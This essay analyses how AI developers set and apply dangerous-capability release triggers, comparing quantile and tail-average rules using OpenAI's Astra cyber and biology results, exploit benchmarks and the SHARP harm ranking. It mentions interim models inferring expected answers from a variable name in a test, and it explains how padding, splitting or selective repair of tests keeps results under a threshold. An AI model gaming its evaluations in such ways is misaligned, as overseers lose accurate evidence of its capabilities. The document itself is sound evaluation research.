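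The remaining evidence came from expert-supervised trials against real software. OpenAI asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, using up to 64 subagents, additional copies of the model working in parallel. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system's core within 12 hours.

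This part of the decision is close to a maximum trigger. OpenAI reports what Astra achieved against each target, not how often it succeeded, and a hundred additional failed runs would not have changed those achievements. The browser trial also shows why a maximum trigger needs a verified outcome. If the experts had not noticed the missing protections, OpenAI would have overestimated the strength of the target in its most important result.

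But the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and the supervised trials covered only two. A strict maximum trigger would require success against just one. OpenAI had to judge that success against these two targets, together with the benchmarks, was good evidence of a more general ability. It seems reasonable to me to infer this about a model working without human guidance, but OpenAI did not measure it directly.

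### Irregular's results

The security lab Irregular also tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

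OpenAI reports this finding in the same card as the designation. The two results don't conflict under a maximum trigger, because one verified success is enough regardless of failures elsewhere. The tests also differed in that Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, while Astra had web access in OpenAI's trials, and the two may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, the finding is relevant to the word "many" in the definition. A reader who saw only Irregular's results would have good reason to doubt that Astra had reached the Critical level.

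Results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, show how much the choice of summary matters. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across all ten was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. If the averages give each scenario equal weight, Astra's success rate on the nine it solved was 5.9/9, or about 66%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's on its six was 2.7/6, or 45%. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and was more reliable on those it solved. A rule that counts scenarios solved at least once would register only the first difference, and it would give the same result if Astra had succeeded once in fifty attempts at each of the nine.

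An average can also hide a weak area. In Irregular's set of smaller challenges, Astra averaged 100% success in both vulnerability research and exploitation and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion. The lower evasion score should reassure people only if an attacker needs all three skills.

### Self-improvement

OpenAI's third domain is AI self-improvement, where it decided that Astra had not reached the High level. One of the five tests contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra's mean score was 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41. OpenAI again compares the mean with a threshold. It states that the score is below its indicative threshold but does not give the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it Astra scored.

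### Other developers

Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed a threshold by setting out the evidence and arguing for a conclusion. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Risk Report of August 2026 and the system cards for its models Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help to stronger, expert-backed groups with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Both thresholds describe what people could do with the model, and neither is a benchmark score. Anthropic might give one extraordinary test run heavy weight or find good reasons to discount it, and an outsider can't predict which.

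Google DeepMind combines scores with judgement. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, critical capability levels mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Tracked capability levels cover less extreme risks. The company compares test results with an alert threshold, which it sets low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and judges whether it has also reached the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. A false alarm leads only to a closer assessment, so an alert threshold would be a natural place to try a tail average.

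xAI has set numerical limits, and one of them is a quantile trigger in all but name. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company made it a condition of deployment that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that it ought to refuse. If an answered query has a severity of 1 and a refused one a severity of 0, xAI's limit corresponds to a quantile trigger at α = 0.95, except that it also fires when the share is exactly 5%. A second limit, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK, corresponds in the same way to the median.

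Like every quantile rule, the limit on restricted queries gives an answer that reveals a trivial fact the same weight as one that supplies a decisive step. Repeated requests also weaken the limit. At a 4% answer rate, 50 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one answer. The limit measures how well the system refuses, so a very capable model can meet it, whereas OpenAI's biology tests count refusals as successes so that they don't hide the model's capability.

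### Judgement or a formula

Developers' most important reason for not letting a formula decide is that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. A low score alone therefore can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability than its testers saw.

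The tests can also be wrong, and a formula based on their scores would have carried those errors into the decision. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, some interim versions of the model inferred the expected number of correct answers from a variable name in the test environment. Astra scored 0% on this test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. In another retired test, on designing DNA sequences, a second computer model judged the results, and OpenAI came to doubt whether higher scores would reflect real biology.

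Anthropic gave a related reason when it introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Its models passed the quick biology tests so easily that the results could no longer support a claim of low risk, though they weren't convincing evidence of high risk either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more capable models were available before the trials ended. OpenAI similarly doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

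Critics reply that a policy with so much room for judgement commits the company to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearer than its predecessor but "underspecified". It objects that the safeguards sections mostly do not state what level of assurance OpenAI must reach, and it expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

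The Astra card partly addresses this complaint, because it gives most of the biology scores and thresholds in full and OpenAI did apply its highest cybersecurity level to its own model. But nobody outside the company could have used the framework to predict that benchmarks and two supervised successes would be enough in cybersecurity, or to work out how many biology tests a model has to pass before OpenAI treats it as High. The developers' reasons explain why a low score should not clear a model, but a company could accept all of them and still commit in advance to adding safeguards whenever a verified result reaches a stated level.

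The table classifies each rule by the statistic that it most resembles.

| Developer and decision | What the developer looks at | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | average scores on four tests, three of them above the threshold after adjustment | mean within each test, then an informal count |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | overall scores on four prediction tests, none of which reached the threshold | mean or similar summary, then an informal count |
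| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | benchmarks and verified successes against a browser and an operating system | close to a maximum, with judgement about "many" systems |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | scores on five tests, including 78.05% on research bugs | mean, then judgement |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | an argued case based on many kinds of evidence | judgement |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | test results against an alert threshold, then a closer assessment | score as an alarm, then judgement |
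| xAI, restricted queries | share of queries answered, with a limit of 1 in 20 | quantile at α = 0.95 |

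## Severity scales and what counts as an outcome

Before replacing one of these rules with a quantile or a tail average, a developer would have to decide which results count as outcomes and how severe each one is. Either choice can change whether a trigger fires, even if the model behaves the same way.

### Which results belong in the distribution

The hundred outcomes in the first example came from 20 tasks with five attempts at each. Real evaluations vary more than that. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model made three attempts at each flaw in each of at least two settings, for a total of 2,337 attempts. In the main setting, the model worked alone. In the coached setting, the testing software prompted it when it got stuck or tried to stop early.

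Coaching raised the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 could turn into building blocks for an attack from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical failures. Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice through 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, combined the two settings and counted 21. A developer that pools all attempts lets the weaker setting dilute the tail. Taking the better setting for each flaw avoids this and seems closer to what a determined attacker would do.

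The choice of tasks can affect harm scores more than the choice of model. In *SHARP*, differences between prompts accounted for 25.8% of the variation in harm scores, and differences between models accounted for 13.9%. The worst 5% of outcomes may therefore depend as much on the prompts as on the model.

Testers also have to decide whose success to measure, and on what task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, an expert or a state. It cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Scoring written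 protocols would have given a much more alarming result than scoring finished laboratory work.

On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview broke into the target in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. The benchmark's headline figure is 157, which makes sense as a measure of skill at exploiting a specified flaw. A release trigger should count all 226, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw worked.

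Refusals raise a similar problem. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, a repackaged version of the benchmark, treats an attempt that produces nothing to grade as an error by default, but a second configuration scores it as zero. This choice can determine whether a quantile trigger fires. Suppose one of the ninety runs in which model B scored 10 was really a refusal. If the developer keeps it as a low score, VaR is still 40. If the developer drops it, 94 of the remaining 99 runs score 40 or less, which is just under 95%. VaR then rises to 60 and the quantile trigger fires, while ES rises only from 80 to 80.2.

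### The best of several attempts

Many benchmarks keep only the best of k attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent and have the same distribution, the best one scores x or less only when all of them do:

P(best of k ≤ x) = P(L ≤ x)^k

The α-quantile of the best of k scores is therefore the quantile of a single attempt at the higher level α^(1/k). A developer that takes the best of five attempts and then looks at the 95th percentile is looking at about the 99th percentile of single attempts, since 0.95^(1/5) is about 0.99.

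Model B shows what this does to a trigger. Its hundred runs become 20 outcomes, one for each task, so ES is the highest score and VaR the second-highest. The result depends on where B's five most dangerous runs occurred:

| How the developer counts B's runs | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs separately | 40 | 80 |
| Best of five, dangerous runs in five different tasks | 90 | 100 |
| Best of five, dangerous runs all in one task | 40 | 100 |

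The quantile trigger, with a threshold of 45, fires only in the middle case, while the tail-average trigger, with a threshold of 65, fires in all three. The tail-average trigger would now also fire for D, whose ES rises from 54 to 100. With only 20 outcomes, though, this trigger depends only on the largest one.

A model's chance of success varies from task to task, so the formula can't replace actual repeated runs. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's published figures, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the reverse-engineering challenges in SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every challenge had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96.2% within four attempts. Sol must have had almost no chance on many of the challenges it failed, and more attempts of the same kind would have helped little.

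### Ranks and distances

A quantile needs only a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a developer replaces every score L with g(L), where g is continuous and strictly increasing, such as a square root or a logarithm. An outcome scores g(x) or less on the new scale exactly when it scored x or less on the old one, so the shares don't change and the quantile moves with the scale:

VaR_α(g(L)) = g(VaR_α(L))

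If the developer rescales the severity scores without changing their order and converts the threshold in the same way, the quantile trigger makes the same decision as before. Expected shortfall (ES) guarantees this only for changes of unit and starting point. Multiplying every score by a positive number a and adding b turns ES into a × ES + b, but other rescalings can reverse which of two models has the higher ES.

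Suppose that the tails of two models, E and F, contain two outcomes each, measured by the damage they would cause:

| Invented model | Two worst outcomes | Mean in dollars | Mean of log10 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | $10 million and $1 billion | $505 million | 8.0 |
| F | $200 million and $200 million | $200 million | 8.3 |

E is worse when we average dollars, but F is worse when we average their logarithms. If the threshold is $300 million, a tail-average trigger in dollars fires only for E. On the logarithmic scale the same threshold is 8.48, and neither model's average reaches it. A quantile ranks the models the same way on both scales. F is worse if the chosen percentile falls on the lower of the two outcomes, and E is worse if it falls on the higher one.

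The two averages disagree because a logarithm counts each tenfold increase equally. Going from $10 million to $100 million adds one point, and so does going from $100 million to $1 billion, although the second step adds ten times as much damage. If the damage is measured in dollars and dollars are what matters, the average in dollars is the right one. A severity score from 0 to 100 usually has no such unit behind it, so whoever designs the scale has to choose how far apart to place different outcomes.

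Some comparisons hold however the severity scale is spaced. If we order two models' tails from worst to least bad, and one model is at least as bad in every position, then its ES is at least as high on every increasing scale. B's tail of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 is worse than A's or C's in this sense, so changing the spacing cannot reverse those comparisons. D's tail of 41, 42, 43, 44 and 100 is worse than A's in one position and better in four, so the order of A and D depends on how far 100 lies above the other scores.

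Comparing ES with a fixed line is more demanding. ES reaches the line on every increasing scale only if every run in the tail reaches it, since rescaling could otherwise lower the runs below the line enough to pull the tail average below it too. With a hundred runs, the five worst must all reach the line, which is the same condition as the quantile trigger under Perrier's definition of VaR. Everything ES adds to the quantile therefore comes from the distances between scores, so a developer that uses ES has to be able to defend those distances.

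Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends running tasks several times at each level of difficulty and finding the level at which the success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Like a quantile, this method only needs the levels to be in the right order, so it avoids the question of how far apart they are. Irregular accepts that the single number loses some nuance. CSIS warns, however, that the difficulty of reaching a harmful outcome does not show how bad the outcome would be. For example, a very hard attack on an obscure device may do less damage than an easy one on a hospital.

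### ExploitBench's sixteen flags

ExploitBench's severity scale divides the route from crashing a program to taking control of it into 16 steps, or flags, in five tiers. Lee and Brumley object to benchmarks that treat a crash as success, because causing a crash is far easier than taking control. The model receives the flawed source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

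| Tier | What the model has shown it can do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | run the part of the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | read or change memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | redirect the program, or run code of its own choice | 2 |

The sandbox is a walled-off area of memory that should keep a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker access to the rest of the process. Software checks every flag, with no human or language model as judge. It runs each submission three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed, to test for the tools an attacker would build. A model therefore can't earn these flags by copying a memory address that happened to work once.

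OpenAI scores each flaw by the number of different flags the model earns across five attempts, divided by 16. If any attempt ends with the model running its own code, the flaw gets full credit. OpenAI then averages the scores of the 41 flaws. Because flags from different attempts are combined, a flaw can score higher than any single attempt would alone.

Other users of the benchmark average over attempts instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, plots the mean share of flags per attempt. Generality Labs also evaluates models by the mean and keeps the combined flags only for inspection. If a model earns all 16 flags in one of five attempts at a flaw, by running its own code, and four flags in each of the others, OpenAI's method gives it 100%, whereas the mean is (16 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 6.4 flags, or 40%. Both are fair summaries, but a threshold set for one can't be meaningfully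 applied to the other.

The flags put outcomes in a sensible order, but they don't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. A model with every flag in tiers 5, 4 and 3 has nine of the 16, or 56%, though it is still confined to the sandbox. Earning all of tier 2 adds five more flags, while taking control of the program, the goal of the exercise, adds only two. The number of flags in a tier reflects how many separate skills the software can check, not how much harm each skill would allow.

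Effort is no better as a measure of the distance between tiers. Lee and Brumley's averages don't support their description of each step as taking roughly ten times as many turns as the last. Among the runs that reached each tier, Mythos Preview first reached tier 5 after an average of 63 turns, tier 3 after 139 and tier 2 after 206. A quantile of the flag count would be easy to defend, but a tail average would need a separate argument about how much worse each tier is than the one below it.

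### What a ceiling does to the tail

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Under OpenAI's scoring, this means Astra ran its own code at least once in five attempts at each of the 41 flaws. The score would have been the same whether it did so in only 41 of the 205 attempts, once per flaw, or in all of them.

A ceiling on the severity scale also removes the main reason for preferring ES to VaR. If the scale in the invented example had stopped at 60, every higher score would have become 60. D's worst run would fall from 100 to 60 and its ES from 54 to 46, the same as A's. All five of B's worst runs would score 60, so ES would no longer reflect that some had been far more dangerous than others. Whenever VaR is at the ceiling, ES equals VaR.

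Tail measures reach their maximum long before the mean does. If each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws counts as one outcome, the worst 5% contains only about two of them. A model that gets full credit on three flaws therefore has a VaR and an ES of 16, the highest possible score. Mythos Preview, with 18 full exploits, and Astra, with 41, would have the same tail average, although their ordinary means would differ.

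On OpenAI's newer version of the test, which uses 20 recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution, so the two pairs of figures may not measure quite the same thing. If 39.0% and 11.5% are shares of attempts that ended in code execution, VaR and ES over those attempts would be at their maximum for both models, because both shares exceed 5%. A harder test restores differences in the mean but does little to separate models by tail average if the best possible result is still the same.

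Outcomes at the ceiling can differ greatly in severity. Lee and Brumley deliberately leave out two later stages of an attack. One is turning a working exploit into a usable weapon, which involves avoiding detection and staying in the system afterwards. The other is making it work reliably on machines whose exact software the attacker doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability is often critical because an attacker may get only one attempt.

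The benchmark's top score can cover very different results, as happened with one of its flaws, CVE-2023-6702. Publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using a technique that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Astra failed to exploit the same flaw, then ran its own code through a different old flaw that it recalled. Both results count as code execution, even though the first took exceptional skill and the second may have depended mainly on recall of published attacks.

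The consequences of running code also depend on where it runs. On ExploitBench, running code means controlling the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over a browser tab. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an attack on a widely used database system that let Astra run code with the database server's privileges. The database attack is probably much worse for an organisation that keeps its customers' records in such a system.

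Developers could add more flags above code execution, but a capable model may soon reach those too. Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench because older tests were too close to saturation to show the large gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and by September Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

Money is a scale with no fixed maximum. In SCONE-bench, which Cheng and colleagues also report, models try to steal cryptocurrency from simulated copies of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds. Anthropic ran it on 12 exploits reported after the models' training data ended and gave each model eight attempts. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12.

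The outcomes here have dollar values, unlike those of most other dangerous capabilities, so the distances between them have a clear meaning, and a tail average would too. But the dollar amounts also depend on things unrelated to the model. Cheng and colleagues convert each theft into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack, so the same exploit would have scored twice as much if the stolen currency had been worth twice as much that day.

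### How SHARP scores harm

*SHARP*, published in January 2026, ranks language models by a tail average. It measures social harm in single answers, such as bias or misleading claims, rather than dangerous capability, and a model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer. It is still useful here because its results show how much depends on the scale.

Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) assess each answer without being told which model wrote it. They answer yes-or-no questions and give ratings from 1 to 10. *SHARP* converts a rating x to (x − 1)/9, which assumes that all steps on the rating scale are equal. It then combines the results into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. For each of the four, it merges the three judges' scores into a value between their mean and their maximum.

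If h₁ to h₄ are the four scores, the overall harm H and the final score L are:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −ln(1 − H)

An answer that scores 0.5 on all four has H = 0.94 and L = 2.77. The table gives the results for all eleven models over the 901 prompts. The tail averages use *SHARP*'s variant of ES.

| Model | Mean of L | Tail average of L | Tail average of H |
|---|---|---|---|
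| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 0.998 |
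| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

*SHARP* argues that the tail separates models much more than the mean does. This is true in absolute terms, but in relative terms the mean separates them more. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is five times the lowest. *SHARP* also reports in its abstract that some models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility, but no pair in the table has similar means and a twofold difference in tail averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closest, and their means differ almost threefold.

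Besides the swap of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *SHARP* presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a case in which the tail changes the decision, but these two models rank seventh and eighth by both the mean and the tail average. The choice of judges affects the ranking more than the choice between those two measures. Leaving out either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge changes the tail ranking by the equivalent of three reversed pairs.

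Taking the logarithm of a dollar loss compresses the largest losses, but *SHARP* takes the negative logarithm of 1 − H, the distance left to the ceiling, which stretches the top of the scale. An H of 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so the step from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as the range from 0 to 0.9. *SHARP* does this because H bunches near 1 in the tail, where the last five models in the table differ by at most 0.004.

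The stretching makes the differences easier to see, but it can't add information that the judges didn't provide. Ratings from 1 to 10 probably can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 reliably enough to justify giving that step so much weight. The top of the scale also depends on a constant, one millionth, that *SHARP* adds inside the logarithm to keep it finite. With this constant, a score of exactly 1 for bias contributes 13.8 to L, but it would contribute 20.7 if the constant were one billionth.

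The scale also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more harmful than Qwen3 235B by the tail average of H, but less harmful by the tail average of L. The difference is far too small to be statistically reliable. Still, at the precision *SHARP* reports, switching between H and L reverses the order of one pair of models, the same number as switching between the mean and the tail average of L. Ranking the models by VaR would give the same order on both scales, because L rises whenever H does.

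## Splitting, padding and fixing tests to stay under a threshold

A developer that has settled on a severity scale can still change whether a result crosses the threshold. It can, in good faith, regroup outcomes, add harmless ones, or fix a few dangerous behaviours and test again. Quantile and tail-average triggers respond differently to regrouping and fixes, but adding harmless outcomes defeats both.

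### Coherent measures

Banks face the regrouping problem whenever they add up the risks of several desks or branches. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a risk measure should have and defines a measure as coherent if it has all four. In the table, ρ is the risk measure and a higher L is worse.

| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
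| Monotonicity | if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | a risk that is never worse never measures higher |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a | adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds it to the measure |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for h > 0 | doubling every outcome doubles the measure |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | the whole never measures more than its parts added together |

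VaR has the first three properties but can violate subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show why this matters with the example of a bank whose branches each hold capital against their own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator can be sure that the branches' combined capital is enough for the whole bank. Acerbi and Tasche consider the property so basic that they refuse to call VaR a risk measure, and they compare relying on VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer.

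Their proof that ES is subadditive is short. Suppose a bank records the losses of two branches on each of a hundred days and picks out the five days with the largest combined loss. On those five days, neither branch can have lost more on average than it did on its own five worst days. The combined tail average is therefore at most the sum of the two branches' separate tail averages.

The argument assumes that the combined loss is the sum of the two separate losses. This assumption can fail when the parts interact. After two banks merge, for example, a loss in one can bring down the other. Similarly, a model that is good at both programming and biology might be able to do things that no test of either skill alone would reveal.

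### Two domains below the line

Suppose a developer tests a model in two independent domains. In each, an outcome has a 4% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. VaR at 0.95 is 0 in both domains, because 96% of outcomes score 0. The sum of the two scores has this distribution:

| Total severity | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% |
| 100 | 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68% |
| 200 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% |

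The chance of at least one catastrophic outcome is 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the sum is 100, even though the VaR of each risk alone is zero.

ES is 4% × 100 / 5% = 80 in each domain. For the sum, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% at 200 and 4.84% at 100, which gives (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2. This satisfies subadditivity because it is below 80 + 80 = 160.

*SHARP* uses a variant, the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR, which does much worse than either. VaR is 0 in each domain, so the variant averages every outcome and gives 4. For the sum, it averages only the outcomes of 100 and 200 and gives 102. Acerbi and Tasche warn that this kind of tail average is not subadditive in general.

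VaR also responds strangely to whether the dangerous outcomes coincide:

| When the two domains score 100 | VaR of the sum | ES of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| never together | 100 | 100 |
| independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| always together | 0 | 160 |

In the last row, the total is 200 in 4% of cases, and VaR is at its lowest.

This matters for release frameworks because developers usually assess each domain separately, as OpenAI does with biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. With a quantile trigger in each domain, a model can pass every test while the chance of a catastrophic result in at least one domain exceeds 5%. With more domains, a smaller risk in each is enough to exceed 5%. If six independent domains each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic result, the chance of at least one is 5.9%.

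Tail averages from separate domains at least limit the total, because the ES of the sum cannot exceed the sum of the domains' ES values. A developer could therefore keep the total ES at or below 120 by allowing 60 in each of two domains. Applying the line of 65 to each domain would not ensure that the total also stays within 65, because two domains that pass at 60 each could have a total ES as high as 120.

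### When severities don't add up

A bank can add its desks' gains and losses because they occur on the same day and are in the same currency. Biology runs and cyberattack runs are separate events, so pairing a random run of each kind describes nothing that happened. Their scores also have no common unit, so a 60 for a laboratory protocol and a 60 for a software exploit don't add up to 120 of anything, and a total of 103.2 has no meaning on a scale that ends at 100. Adding is defensible if both scores estimate the same quantity, such as deaths or dollars, and the sum describes something specific, such as the harm one group could do with the model in a year.

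Taking the worse of the two scores requires less, because the developer only needs to know which of two outcomes in different domains is more severe. In the example, the worse score is 100 with a probability of 7.84%, so VaR and ES are both 100. The developer could also pool all the runs in one list, but that measures something different. If the domains have equally many runs, 4% of the pooled runs score 100, so VaR is still 0 and ES is still 80, however many domains the developer adds.

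The safeguard determines whether a developer needs a combined figure. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions does nothing against cyberattacks, so a developer should decide whether to add it based on biology results alone. A combined figure makes more sense for a safeguard such as protecting the model's weights from theft, which reduces the risk in every domain.

### Dividing one risk into many

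Galichon (2021), in *The VaR at Risk*, shows how far a firm could exploit VaR's lack of subadditivity. Suppose each subsidiary has to hold capital equal to its VaR. The firm divides its range of possible losses into bands, each with a probability below 5%, and assigns each band to a different subsidiary. A subsidiary pays the whole loss if it falls in its band, and nothing otherwise. Every subsidiary therefore has a VaR of zero, and the firm holds no capital although its total risk is unchanged. If a single loss amount is too likely to fit in any band, the firm can pick a subsidiary at random to pay it.

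Galichon does not let any subsidiary's VaR fall below zero. Wang (2016) reports in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement* that, without this restriction, a firm can reduce its total VaR without limit by splitting. Wang also reports that, within two broad families of measures that between them include VaR and ES, only coherent measures leave nothing to gain from splitting.

The same trick works on test results. Suppose a model scores 100 on each of a hundred runs, five for each of twenty types of attack. For each type, the developer lists all hundred runs and enters a 0 for every run of another type. Each list then has five scores of 100 and 95 scores of 0. VaR is 0 on every list, even though the model succeeded in every run, while ES is 100. The trick depends on including the unrelated runs. If each list contained only its own five runs, VaR would also be 100.

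The quantile rule is safer than the tail average when runs are divided into separate, shorter lists. If more than 5% of all runs reach the line, more than 5% must do so in at least one of the parts, so the quantile trigger will fire somewhere. A tail-average trigger can fail to fire in every part even when it would fire on the pooled list. Suppose a model scores 100 in three of a hundred runs in one domain and 0 in the rest, and scores 60 in all hundred runs in another. ES is 60 in both domains, below the line of 65. In the pooled list of 200, the ten worst runs are three at 100 and seven at 60, and their average is 72. Coherence does not rule this out, because it concerns adding losses, not merging lists.

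Pooling can also hide a problem. C's six runs at 50 set off the quantile trigger. But if the developer pools C's runs with those from a second domain in which the model scored like A, nine of 200 runs (4.5%) reach the line of 45, and the trigger stays off. A developer whose domains share a severity scale would therefore do well to compute the trigger for each domain and for the pooled runs.

### Padding

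The second domain in the last example contained some dangerous results, but a developer can dilute the tail more easily by adding tests on which no model would do anything dangerous. The table shows how adding results that score 0 affects B, whose tail-average trigger originally fired.

| Results at 0 added to B | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 | 65 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 1,900 | 0 | 15 |

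With 100 added results, the worst 5% of the list grows from five runs to ten. It now includes the five runs at 40, so ES is (60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100 + 5 × 40) / 10 = 60 and the trigger no longer fires, even though the model is exactly as dangerous as before. Adding 61 results is enough to stop the trigger from firing.

The quantile trigger is no more robust. C set it off because six of its 100 runs reached the line. Adding 20 harmless results lowers that share from 6% to 5%, which is low enough to turn the trigger off.

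Padding amounts to lowering the confidence level without announcing it. If a developer adds k harmless results to n real ones, VaR and ES at level α on the longer list equal VaR and ES on the original list at the level

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)(n + k)/n

as long as α′ is above zero. With n = k = 100, a nominal 0.95 becomes 0.90. With k = 1,900 it falls to zero, and ES is just the mean of B's original hundred runs, 15.

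A team might pad a test unintentionally, by adding easy tasks to check that its software works or by extending the test to more languages in which the model happens to be weak. To prevent this, the developer can declare a fixed test population before it sees any results from the model. The declaration has to cover the tasks, their weights, the number of attempts, the elicitation and the treatment of errors and refusals, since changing any of these can change the tail. It should also state α and the threshold.

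Keeping the same tasks permanently would cause other problems, because tasks leak into training data and strong models reach the top of the scale. A developer can still replace tasks if it does so between models and reports a few models' results on both the old and new sets, so that readers can see how much of a change in results came from the new tasks. The developer can also put new tasks in a separate group with its own trigger, so they cannot dilute the old tasks' results.

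Padding a test with harmless results cannot lower the score under a maximum trigger, or under a rule that always averages the five worst runs regardless of the total. But additional runs can still raise the score under both rules, which gives a developer that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to test less.

### Selective repair

Developers often find a dangerous behaviour, train the model to avoid it and test again. A trigger should encourage this, but the rule it uses affects which behaviours are worth fixing.

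Suppose the developer of C lowers two of the six runs at 50 to 10. Only four runs now reach the threshold of 45, so VaR falls from 50 to 40 and the quantile trigger turns off. Fixing just one run would have turned it off. Those four runs are as dangerous as before, but the developer has no further reason to work on them.

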